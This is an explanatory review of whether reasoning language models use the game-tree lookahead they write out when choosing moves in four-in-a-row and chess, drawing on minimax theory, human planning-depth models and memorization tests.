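# Whether language models use the lookahead they write: value backup and myopic choice in board games

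## Game trees, position scores and reasoning traces

Lookahead in a board game means working out, before making a move, how the opponent might reply, what one could play in return, and so on. Chess and draughts programs have relied on it since the 1950s. Large language models now write text that resembles lookahead. When a user gives a model a board position and asks for a move, it often writes out pages of possible continuations before answering.

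A language model could write out continuations several turns deep and still choose its move by how the board looks right after it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, concluded that this is roughly what happens in four-in-a-row, a game similar to tic-tac-toe but larger. Understanding how this can be tested requires a few ideas from the theory of game-playing programs.

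### Trees, plies and scores

In chess, a "move" usually means one turn by each side. Programmers therefore call one player's turn a *ply*, so 20 chess moves make 40 plies. The *game tree* of a position consists of its legal moves, the legal replies to each of them, the replies to those, and so on. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about a thousand possibilities for one turn by each side and about 10¹²⁰ ways to play a 40-move game. A machine that checked one of these games every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

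So players consider only a small part of the game tree, called the *search tree*. It has the current position at the root, followed by some candidate moves, some replies and sometimes counter-replies. A *leaf* is a position in the search tree after which the player considered nothing further, even if the game could continue. Search depth is the number of plies looked ahead, and search breadth is the number of candidate moves considered. Increasing either takes more work. A player who considers 30 options at each of four plies reaches 810,000 leaves.

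A leaf that ends the game has an exact value: win, loss or draw. Any other leaf needs an estimate, and a *heuristic function* supplies one by scoring the position from features visible on the board, with no lookahead at all. Usually, as Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs, sets it out, the function is a weighted sum,

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s),

where each f measures one feature of the position s and each c sets how much that feature counts. Shannon's illustration for chess gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It took off half a point for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a point for every legal move available, and subtracted the same total for the other side. In four-in-a-row the natural features are pieces near the centre and unblocked lines of two or three.

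Such a score can be very misleading in the middle of an exchange. In Shannon's example, White captures Black's queen and is nine points up by the formula, but Black recaptures on the next ply and the material is level again. Suppose White could instead win a pawn safely. A player who scores the board right after each candidate move would trade queens, because 9 is more than 1. Looking one ply further lowers the score for the trade to 0, so the player would take the pawn instead. Shannon concluded that the formula applies only in "relatively quiescent positions", and that a player should follow captures and forced sequences until the position calms down.

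*Minimax backup* turns the leaf scores from a search into a choice of move. It works from the leaves towards the root, with every score taken from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move at the root. A position takes the highest value among the positions that follow it when it is that player's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will pick the move that is worst for the player. The line in which both sides make their best moves is the *principal variation*.

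### One small tree, worked through

Suppose a position has three candidate moves, A, B and C. The heuristic function scores the position right after A at 2.0, after B at 1.0 and after C at 0.2. The player has also considered two replies to A, leading to positions that score −3.0 and 1.0, and two replies to B, leading to positions that score 0.5 and 0.8. The player has considered no reply to C, so C is a leaf. Chen and colleagues define three rules for choosing a move from a tree like this, and the table shows the result of each.

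| Candidate | Scores after the replies | Myopic rule | Full-tree rule | Discount rule, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0, 1.0 | **2.0** | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.5, 0.8 | 1.0 | **0.5** | **0.75** |
| C | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The *myopic rule* takes the score right after each candidate move and ignores everything deeper. It picks A.

The *full-tree rule* applies minimax backup from all the leaves. After A it is the opponent's turn, so A is worth the lower of −3.0 and 1.0, which is −3.0. The rule does not use the 2.0 that made A attractive, because a position's own score counts only when the tree has no replies beneath it. B is worth 0.5 and C keeps its score of 0.2, so the rule picks B.

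The *discount rule* mixes the two. The value of every position with something beneath it is (1 − γ) times its own score plus γ times the value backed up from below, where the weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, A scores 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × (−3.0) = −0.5 and B scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the rule picks B. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule. In this tree, the rule picks A when γ is below 2/9 (about 0.22) and B when it is above. The mixing repeats at each level, so a leaf's weight shrinks with depth. At γ = 0.5, a leaf four plies down has a weight of one eighth.

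Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, treat myopic play and full search as the same procedure run on different trees. A tree that stops at the candidate moves gives myopic play, and one that extends to the end of the game gives perfect play. Between these extremes, the choice depends on which positions the tree contains. In the example, if the player had overlooked the reply that scores −3.0, A would back up 1.0 and be chosen. A would also be chosen if the player had searched one ply past that reply and found a counter-reply worth 4.0. The reply would then be worth 4.0, because the player could choose the counter-reply, and A would be worth 1.0, the lower of its two replies' values. C's score of 0.2 is compared directly with values that account for a reply, even though the player has not examined any replies to C.

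Deeper search normally improves play, and game programmers rely on this. Plaat describes an exception called search pathology, in which repeatedly taking maxima can amplify errors in the leaf scores, so that a deeper search gives a worse estimate. Plaat adds that this rarely happens in practice. Still, a player with an unreliable heuristic function has some reason to distrust distant leaves, so a myopic choice is not necessarily a mistake.

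### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model takes the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further to write a long stretch of text, called the *reasoning trace*, before its answer.

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which argues against anthropomorphizing the tokens a model writes before its answer, describes how the training works, using DeepSeek-R1 as its example. The model receives a problem, generates a trace, and ends with a marked answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training then makes sequences that end in right answers more likely and those that end in wrong answers less likely. Because the program checks only the answer, it does not reward a trace for having correct steps, or an answer for following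 from them. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore object to the phrase "reasoning trace" and prefer "derivational trace", which does not presuppose that the text records any reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 shows users its whole reasoning trace, whereas OpenAI's o1 hides its trace and sometimes supplies a summary. The summary is of little use for reconstructing a search tree because it leaves out the moves that the model considered and dropped.

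Every token in the trace becomes input for all the tokens after it, including those that name the move, so the trace can influence the move. But the board position is also in the input, and the network may draw much information from it without using the written steps.

### Whether language models can plan

The case against comes from the same group. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that a system that spends the same time on each token, however hard the question, cannot be reasoning its way to an answer and is more likely retrieving something close to one. Their evidence came from planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks into a required pattern. On average, only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 produced ran without error and reached the goal. Disguising the names of actions and objects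 makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 block problems under the ordinary names and none of 600 under deceptive ones. Later that year, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1 scored far higher than its predecessors on the group's benchmark but still well short of a full score.

Results increasingly favor the other side, which holds that language models can plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, many of them much larger than those in earlier tests, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner; GPT-3.5 had solved none. When all the names were replaced with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. These results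 make it hard to maintain that language models cannot solve planning problems.

Both camps have argued mainly from outcomes, as Chen and colleagues point out, but outcomes don't show how the models solve the problems. Corrêa and colleagues report that in the block problems, Gemini's reasoning text often followed a well-known recipe: put every block on the table, then build the goal from scratch. Carried out correctly, this recipe always yields a valid plan without comparing possible futures. A success rate counts a plan found this way the same as one found by deep search.

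### Three separate questions

For board games, the dispute involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model writes lookahead, whether the written lookahead affects the move, and, if so, whether it does so by minimax backup.

The trace shows whether a model writes out lookahead, and many reasoning models do. This leaves largely open whether the model uses that lookahead to choose its move, because it might write out the whole A/B/C tree, including the damaging reply to A, and then play A.

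Text can look like a search without functioning as one. Kambhampati and colleagues describe how their group trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to find paths through mazes. Each training maze came with a step-by-step record of a standard path-finding algorithm solving it. The group then trained other models on records that belonged to the wrong mazes. These models still found correct paths at a high rate, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed right and wrong records. The group attributes this to a consistent pattern in the training text mattering more than its meaning. The models were built only for mazes, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that it happens in general-purpose models.

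For general-purpose models, the effect of written steps on the answer seems to depend on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in correct chains of reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. They corrupted the arithmetic differently from the other two, which makes the comparison less clear. But when they applied numerical changes to both easy and hard arithmetic, the changes misled the model 16 times as often on the hard problems.

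Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Reasoning Theater* by applying probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. Using a probe to stop the model early cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on those questions and up to 30% on difficult science questions, at similar accuracy. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term *pre-committed answer* for an answer that the model has settled on before it writes the reasoning.

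None of these tasks is a game, and the percentages do not carry over to one. A single game also contains both trivial and very hard positions. In four-in-a-row, Chen and colleagues found that deleting the passages about the chosen candidate often changed the move, while deleting only the deeper plies rarely did, a difference that a yes-or-no test of whether the trace matters would have missed.

Even where written lookahead affects the move, the model may combine the leaf scores in some way other than minimax backup. In the example tree, a player who averages the replies instead of assuming the worst one gets −1.0 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.2 for C, and plays B. A player who rules out any candidate with a reply below zero and takes the best immediate score among the rest also plays B. A model whose trace had no influence could play B too, if the network worked out the replies internally or if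 its own weighting of the features favoured B from the start. All of these players choose the same move as the full-tree rule here, so telling them apart requires many moves, including some from positions where the rules disagree.

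## How search depth was measured in human players

Psychologists who study planning have less evidence to work with, because people leave no written trace of their thinking. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, but their narrations did not separate strong players from weak ones, according to the review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). Researchers now mostly study the moves people make. They write a program that chooses moves the way they suspect people do, adjust its settings until it predicts a particular person's moves, and use the program's search as an estimate of the person's.

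In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues measured how deeply people search when playing four-in-a-row. Chen and colleagues later adapted the method to language models, reading the search tree from the written trace instead of inferring it.

The board has 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to line up four in any direction wins. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces do not drop to the bottom. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many to search exhaustively, but a few visible patterns capture most of what matters in a position. Chess has proved much harder to model, and according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in it.

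### Scoring a position

The heuristic function, written here for the case in which Black is choosing the move, is

V(s) = w₀ · centre(s) + c_B Σ wᵢnᵢ(s, Black) − c_W Σ wᵢnᵢ(s, White) + noise.

In the centre term, each Black piece adds 1 divided by its distance from the middle of the board, and each White piece subtracts the same. A piece right next to the middle counts 2, and a piece in a corner counts about 0.23. The n's count four patterns, each with its own weight:

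- connected twos: two adjacent pieces with enough empty squares around them to make four
- unconnected twos: two pieces with a gap, on a line of four squares whose other two squares are empty
- threes: three pieces on a line of four squares whose last square is empty, which is an immediate threat
- fours: a completed line

The noise is a random number with mean zero, drawn afresh for every position.

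The multipliers c_B and c_W depend on whose turn it is. The player to move gets a scaling factor C, and the other player gets 1, because the player to move can win at once with a three, while the other player's three can still be blocked.

The factor C matters a good deal for a player who does not look ahead. Suppose a three is worth 4 points and C is 2. If Black builds a three and leaves a White three standing, White moves next, so White's three counts double and the threes contribute 4 − 2 × 4 = −4. If Black blocks White's three instead, they contribute 0. Black will block without considering any reply, because the score already includes some of what a search would find one ply later.

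### Growing the tree

Two features make the program err the way people do. On rare moves it lapses and plays at random. On all others it first drops some patterns, each with a fixed probability, so that a particular three may go unnoticed for the whole of that move. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select a leaf by following the principal variation from the current position to its end, using the values found so far.
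2. Expand the leaf by adding the position after each legal move and scoring it with V.
3. Prune the new positions, discarding any whose score is worse than the best one by more than a threshold.
4. Back up the new values along the principal variation by minimax.
5. Stop with a fixed probability, and otherwise go back to step 1. The program also stops if it has settled whether the game is won, lost or drawn.

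At the end it plays the candidate move with the highest value. This procedure is called *best-first search* because it searches further along whichever line currently looks best.

Van Opheusden and colleagues illustrate the search with a position in which Black has two candidate moves, scoring 2.3 and 1.8. The program expands the first and finds replies that lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that leads to 0.3, so the first candidate's score falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The principal variation now runs through the second candidate, so the program expands that one next. If it had stopped one round earlier, it would have played the first candidate.

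The program prunes moves before it checks whether anyone has won, so it can discard a winning move if it has dropped the pattern for a completed four. People sometimes miss such moves too.

### Inferring a tree from moves

Ten numbers define a player in this model: the five weights, C, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability, the rate of dropped patterns and the lapse rate. Researchers do not observe the player's search tree, but they can infer which settings would have made the player's moves likely. For example, it is hard for a program that stops searching early to imitate a person who keeps avoiding moves that look good but lose several plies later.

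Van Opheusden and colleagues used simulation to estimate the probability that the program plays a given move, because calculating it exactly would mean summing over every combination of dropped patterns, noise and stopping times. Roughly, they ran the program repeatedly in the same position until it produced the participant's move, and the more runs this took, the lower the estimated probability. A separate routine searched for values of the program's ten settings that made all of a participant's moves most probable. Fitting one model to one participant took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

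In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit, making about 137 moves each. The researchers fitted the program's settings to four fifths of a participant's moves and predicted the remaining fifth, rotating until they had predicted every move. The program correctly predicted the participant's move 40.8% of the time. With 20 empty squares, a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

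Planning depth is calculated from the fitted settings. The researchers ran each participant's program ten times in each of the 5,482 positions from the first experiment and averaged the length of the principal variation. The result depends mainly on the stopping probability (rank correlation −0.87). A depth of 5 is therefore an average, over a standard set of positions, for the program that best imitates a participant, and not a measurement of how far that person looked ahead on any one move.

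### Removing parts of the model

Van Opheusden and colleagues removed parts of the program one at a time and refitted the rest to find out which parts the predictions needed. The no-tree version stops after the first round, so it plays myopically. *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning with a two-player board game* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, gives the fit of each version. The table restates each fit as average negative log-likelihood per move, where lower is better.

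| Version | Misfit per move |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1.95 |
| Without the scaling factor C | 1.96 |
| Without unconnected twos | 1.97 |
| Without the search tree | 1.98 |
| Without fours | 1.98 |
| Without dropped patterns | 2.00 |
| Without the centre term | 2.03 |
| Without connected twos | 2.04 |
| Without threes | 2.21 |

Every removal worsens the model's fit, but removing the tree has a surprisingly small effect. A difference of 0.03 means that the full model gave the played move about 1.03 times the probability that the no-tree version did. For removing threes, the ratio is about 1.3. Over 137 moves, a difference of 0.03 per move makes the whole sequence about 60 times as probable under the full model, but the difference would be too small to see in a few games.

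Part of the explanation is that the estimates of almost every other setting shifted when the researchers removed the tree, and a myopic player with suitable weights can imitate a searcher much of the time. To find positions where the two versions differed, the researchers ran both on every position from the first experiment, with 200 sets of fitted settings. The positions where they differed most offered several reasonable moves whose merits became clear only many plies later. In one, the no-tree version picked a losing move, while the full model found a draw that depended on a forced sequence of 10 moves.

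The moves are weaker evidence of what kind of search people do. Versions of the model that explored every branch to the same depth, or always ran the same number of search rounds, fit the moves almost as well as best-first search. A version that averaged the results of simulated games instead of using minimax backup fit poorly. But it also replaced the heuristic scores with those simulated games, so its poor fit is weak evidence about backup.

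### Response times and eye movements

A model fitted only to moves could predict them for the wrong reasons, so van Opheusden and colleagues tested it on data that the fitting had not used. To predict response times, they added a rule that ends the search once the preferred move has stayed the same for 50 rounds. The search then ends early when the opponent threatens to win, and lasts longer when several moves look similar because the preferred move keeps changing. The number of rounds correlated with how long people took (0.35 on average, on a logarithmic scale). The threshold of 50 was arbitrary, but values from about 30 to 100 gave similar results.

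Van Opheusden and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten people during play and compared the squares they looked at with the squares the program visited in its search. The correlation averaged 0.54. In the preprint, they broke this down by depth and included the square the person finally chose as a separate predictor, so that people looking at their own choice could not produce the result. Squares as deep as seven plies in the principal variation still helped predict where people looked, though squares near the root helped most.

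The eye data are the most direct evidence that people consider later moves, but a glance at a square does not show whether the person is imagining a move there, imagining a reply there or just checking for threats. The recordings also supported the idea of dropped patterns. In four of five example positions where a player missed a win or a block, the player had not looked at the crucial square.

### How deep people look, and what practice changes

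The fitted depth for most people was between 4 and 6 plies. To see how depth changes with practice, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play computer opponents over five sessions. The participants' playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns.

The researchers then related strength to depth, to the rate of dropped patterns and to heuristic quality, meaning how closely the heuristic scores match the true outcome under perfect play. By this estimate, deeper search contributed 36 of the 90 points and better attention contributed 46, while a decline in heuristic quality took away 6.6. That leaves about 15 points unexplained, and the margins of error on the two gains are more than 10 points each. The split is a rough estimate rather than a measured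 effect, because it rests on correlations between players' settings and their ratings. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth and attention also improved, as did heuristic quality, which started lower.

Another experiment tested the depth estimate by limiting players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as a measure of search should, by about 0.6 plies from the shortest limit to the longest. People did not play better with more time, however. In the model, this is because they overlooked more patterns under the longest limit.

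Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that 4 to 6 plies is deeper than participants report and deeper than earlier studies found. They offer two explanations. First, noise builds up along each branch, so the program's plan is concrete for the first few moves but loose for later ones. Second, the program stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled, which people tend not to do. The early-stopping rule from the response-time test lowers the depth estimates by an amount that depends on its threshold, which cannot be determined from the moves. The link between expertise and depth held across a range of thresholds, so the comparison between players is more reliable than the absolute depth.

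The researchers did not run the usual, more basic check of generating moves from a program with known settings and seeing whether the fitting recovers them. Each fit took an hour, and they decided the check would take too much computing time. Instead they fitted the same data twice, and the two depth estimates correlated at 0.86 across participants. Estimates from different sessions by the same person correlated at 0.51. These results show that the estimate is fairly stable, but not that it is correct.

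### Newcomers to a game

People may search much less in a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, designed 121 games in which players place pieces on a grid, varying the board, the length of the winning line and the rules. Their "Intuitive Gamer" model looks one ply ahead. It scores each legal move by how long a line it would build, how long an opposing line it would block and how near the centre it is, then picks a move at random, strongly favouring high scores. To judge a game as a whole, the model plays it against itself about six times in this way. "Fast and flat" refers to these few, shallow simulations.

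Before anyone had played, 238 people estimated how likely each side was to win. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in their average estimates, about as much as was possible given how much people disagreed with one another. Collins and colleagues also built an "Expert Gamer" based on van Opheusden's model. It searched to a depth of about five and accounted for 65% of the variation.

Then 302 people played some of the games, one round of each, making 9,892 moves. The one-ply model gave their moves about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and it fit the moves best in 37 of 41 games. The exceptions included tic-tac-toe, which everyone already knew, and games in which completing a line loses. Late in a game, versions that searched deeper fit about as well, perhaps because fewer legal moves remain to consider.

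This is hard to reconcile with van Opheusden's beginners, whose estimated depth was already about 5.5 plies in their first session. Practice is one possible reason, since those beginners played the same game for half an hour and Collins's newcomers played a single round. The modelling also differs. Collins and colleagues gave every player the same weights and the same degree of randomness, and took the Expert Gamer's amount of search from the earlier four-in-a-row data without refitting it to the newcomers. The Expert Gamer also scores the whole board, while the one-ply model scores only the lines through the square in question, so a difference in how well the two models fit people's moves doesn't reflect depth alone.

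The conflict is also smaller because the version of the model without a search tree did well in van Opheusden's own data. On most moves, a one-ply model with well-chosen weights describes people's choices nearly as well as a search model does. The evidence that people look further ahead comes largely from positions where the two models predict different moves.

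## Choosing positions where search and threat-spotting disagree

A *diagnostic position* is one in which the full-tree rule and the myopic rule choose different moves. Such positions occur only occasionally in ordinary play. Chen and colleagues collected 9,696 traces from a four-in-a-row tournament between language models, discarded the unusable turns and fitted the rules to the rest. Exactly one rule predicted the move on 1,748 turns. It was the myopic rule on 1,236 of them and the full-tree rule on 512.

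A researcher who picks positions in advance can learn more from far fewer moves. Picking them takes care, because a position can seem to require search when spotting threats is enough.

### What each rule predicts

The rules differ in more than the move they produce. The table lists four tests and, for each rule, the result expected from a player who follows it exactly.

| Test | Myopic rule | Full-tree rule | Discount rule | No-tree rule |
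|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in a diagnostic position | The candidate that looks best at once | The candidate with the best backed-up value | Either, depending on γ | The best-looking legal move, even if the trace never mentions it |
| Changing the score of one deep leaf | No effect | A new move, if that leaf settles which candidate is best | As for the full-tree rule, but weaker the deeper the leaf | No effect |
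| Lengthening the winning line | Accuracy drops once the line is longer than the threat features cover | Accuracy holds up to the depth of the tree, then drops | Accuracy declines gradually | As for the myopic rule |
| Longer thinking | Helps only by adding candidates | Helps by adding candidates or deeper plies | Helps mostly by adding candidates if γ is small | No effect |

Changing a leaf's score is a useful test only if it would change the move the full-tree rule picks. In the small tree with candidates A, B and C, the rule picked B because one reply to A scored −3.0. Raising that score above 0.5 would switch the choice to A. Raising the 0.8 under B to 5.0 would not affect the choice, since the opponent would still choose the reply worth 0.5. A player who searches properly will therefore keep the same move after most changes to single leaves, so an unchanged move after a random edit is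 poor evidence of myopia.

Testing longer thinking is easy, but the results are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues entered GPT-OSS-120B in the tournament at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the same network produced larger search trees and won more games, which the researchers treat as causal evidence that search effort improves play. But a larger tree usually contains more candidate moves, and a myopic player also improves when a good move is added to its list. Across all the models with readable traces, breadth predicted the win rate, and depth did not improve the prediction after controlling for breadth. A cleaner test would keep the candidate moves fixed and increase only the depth.

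### Threat counts already contain some lookahead

As the example with the scaling factor C showed, a player with a heavy penalty for opposing threes will block them without considering a reply. A player that also counts its own threes can do more without considering a reply. The two stretches of seven squares below each come from a row of the four-in-a-row board. X is a Black piece, O is a White piece and a dot is an empty square. Black has just moved.

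`O . X X X . O`

`O X X X . X O`

The formula counts two threes in each row. In the upper row, the two threes have different empty squares. White can fill only one, so Black completes four on the other. If a three is worth 4 points, this pattern adds 8 to the score of the move that made it, so a myopic player will tend to choose that move and find a win three plies deep without searching.

In the lower row, the two threes share one empty square, so White can stop both with a single piece, but the formula still adds 8. Looking one ply ahead to White's reply shows the difference between the rows, but no choice of weight for threes can capture it, because both rows contain two threes.

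Positions with an immediate win, a forced block or a genuine double threat therefore do little to distinguish the rules. Better positions have an advantage that appears too late for the features to detect. For example, Black makes a three, White has to block it, Black's next piece makes two threes at once, White blocks one and Black completes the other. That takes five plies. After the first, the board has only a single Black three, which the formula scores no higher than any other. If another candidate move makes a three and also adds a connected two, the myopic rule ranks that move higher.

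One could also add a feature for this pattern, and another for the next longer one. A formula with enough features could imitate a search of any depth. A player is therefore myopic only relative to a particular set of features, and a position that distinguishes search from this five-feature formula may not distinguish it from a player who has learned more features.

### A sacrifice scored at three depths

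Chess offers clearer cases, because good moves often lose material at first. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's usual search. In one position from the paper, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

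With Shannon's piece values, the material count right after the knight move is 0, since neither side has lost anything yet. One ply later, White is a knight down and the count is −3. A three-ply search reaches the checkmate. A two-ply search therefore scores the winning move lower than a count with no search does, and a player who looks two plies ahead would do worse here than one who picks at random among the quiet moves.

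Suppose White could instead win a pawn safely, for a lasting score of 1. The myopic rule (1 against 0) and a two-ply search (1 against −3) both choose the pawn, and only the three-ply search chooses the sacrifice.

Under the discount rule, a player who gives deeper positions almost no weight would still find the mate, because checkmate scores so highly. If checkmate scores 1,000, the knight move is worth γ × [(1 − γ) × (−3) + γ × 1,000], which exceeds 1 once γ passes about 0.03. Forced wins can therefore be used to detect a player who ignores deep leaves completely, but not to measure how much weight a player gives them. Measuring that weight requires leaves whose scores differ by amounts similar to the scores right after the candidate moves.

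Nor does finding a sacrifice prove that the player searched. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image-generating networks to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. Their image model draws one move per picture and never lists or compares alternatives. In one puzzle it could have captured an undefended rook; it offered its queen instead, then offered it a second time, and gave mate. On 1,001 sacrifice puzzles held out of training, this model chose the right move 46.3% of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position was right 16.4% of the time. Three million solved puzzles had given the network a much richer sense of what a promising position looks like than a material count has. (Jenner and colleagues report signs that Leela's network represents later moves internally, so an absence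 of visible search does not settle what happens inside a network either.)

The test therefore gives stronger evidence against value backup than for it. A player who takes the pawn has probably not backed up the value of the mate, but one who gives up the knight may have searched, recognised the pattern, or seen the puzzle before.

### Building a set of positions

A set of test positions needs correct answers that are worked out independently of the rules under test. Late four-in-a-row positions can be solved exactly, because with ten empty squares left there are at most about 3.6 million orders in which to fill them. For earlier positions, van Opheusden and colleagues ran their own best-first search without noise or pruning for up to 200,000 rounds. This settled almost every position, and they recorded the rest as draws. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a diagnostic set should leave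 the unsettled positions out.

Each position should also have only one winning move. Razlighi and colleagues show a Connect Four position from their hard set in which six of the seven columns keep the win, so a random move would usually pass the test. Across all 1,000 hard Connect Four positions, a simple one-move heuristic kept the win 60.4% of the time and their image model 67.5%. It is hard to detect search with a test that a shallow rule passes this often.

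The next filter uses a weaker evaluator. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and used a network with 390,000 parameters as the weak player. They discarded every puzzle in which this small network gave any of the solver's moves more than 10% probability. They also required the full-size network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

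The filter also changed the mix of puzzles. In 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent replied on the square the solver had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. After filtering, the share was 83%. A player's score on the filtered set therefore mostly measures skill with sacrifices and doesn't show how often lookahead matters in a normal game.

For four-in-a-row, the obvious weak evaluator is the myopic rule itself. But the rule's choice of move depends on its weights, and the weights that best describe the language model under test aren't known beforehand. The positions where the rule chooses the wrong move may therefore change with the weights. One solution is to sample many plausible sets of weights and keep the positions where the rule chooses wrongly under nearly all of them.

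Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 positions for language models, uses a simpler filter. Its position generator plays chess engines against each other and keeps positions where one move is clearly best and the engine to move missed it. It then removes every position in which the best move captures an undefended piece, or captures a valuable piece with a less valuable one. Those are the positions where counting material would most often give the right move.

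The last step is to choose the positions that say most about the rules. Van Opheusden and colleagues did this for an experiment in which people picked between two given moves. They selected positions with high *mutual information* between the move and the settings of their program, which is the average amount by which seeing the move reduces uncertainty about the settings. The same quantity works for choosing between rules. With two rules that are equally plausible at the start,

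information = H(average of the two predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose both rules give 90% to the same move. The information is zero, however difficult the position may be. If one rule gives 90% to move A and the other gives 90% to move B, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the position yields 0.53 bits. If the rules only lean towards different moves, at 60–40 and 40–60, the yield is 0.03 bits. One sharp position is worth about 18 of these.

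People's choices in positions selected this way are hard to predict, by design. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted their program to each person's games, then used it to predict which of the two moves that person would choose. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Remembered answers

A model that has seen a position before can play the best move without searching or recognizing threats. That move looks the same as one found by deep search, and it looks more impressive when the winning line is longer.

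Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three sets of 500 positions that varied in familiarity. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers generated the nearby positions by playing ten random moves for each side and discarding any position found in the database. They made the random positions by scattering up to ten pieces per side, plus the kings, over the board. They scored each move by how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) it lost compared with the engine's choice, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

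| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Familiar: loss / illegal | Nearby: loss / illegal | Random: loss / illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 / 0.2% | 207 / 8.2% | 729 / 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 / 2.2% | 434 / 17.0% | 830 / 72.0% |

Reasoning helped a lot but did not remove the pattern. With moderate effort, GPT-5 lost 12 centipawns per move in the familiar positions and 299 in the random ones, although it wrote about five times as many tokens on the random ones. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning, at least in its current form, mainly amplifies what a model has already memorized.

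The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The sets differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. Even Leela Chess Zero, which learned only by playing itself, lost from about 4 to about 54 centipawns per move, depending on the set. The rise in illegal moves is stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. It also complicates tests of depth, because a model that loses track of the pieces cannot correctly score positions several plies ahead. Such a model may look myopic in a random position when its real problem is following the board.

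Near repeats of training positions are a danger as well as exact ones. Only 17 of the 10,000 test positions that Razlighi and colleagues used also appeared in their training lines, and the model had not trained directly on any of them. Yet copying the move from a training position was right 52.9% of the time when the two positions differed on at most four squares, and 8.7% of the time when they differed on 13 to 16.

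Test positions should therefore be new but still look like normal play. To produce such positions, Epoch AI's generator plays each side's first six moves at random, then lets an engine of limited strength continue. Chen and colleagues chose four-in-a-row partly because chess and Go appear far more often in the text that models learn from. A model could still apply the idea of a double threat from tic-tac-toe, but it would then be spotting threats rather than recalling an answer.

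Mirror images provide another check. Reflecting a four-in-a-row board left to right doesn't change the game, so a player who analyzes the position should play the reflected move. The myopic rule and the full-tree rule both do this, so the check tests for memorized moves rather than search depth.

### When the model hides its trace

Thirteen of the 27 models in the tournament, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned only a summary of their reasoning or none at all, so Chen and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Researchers have to infer how these models choose from their moves alone, as psychologists do with human players.

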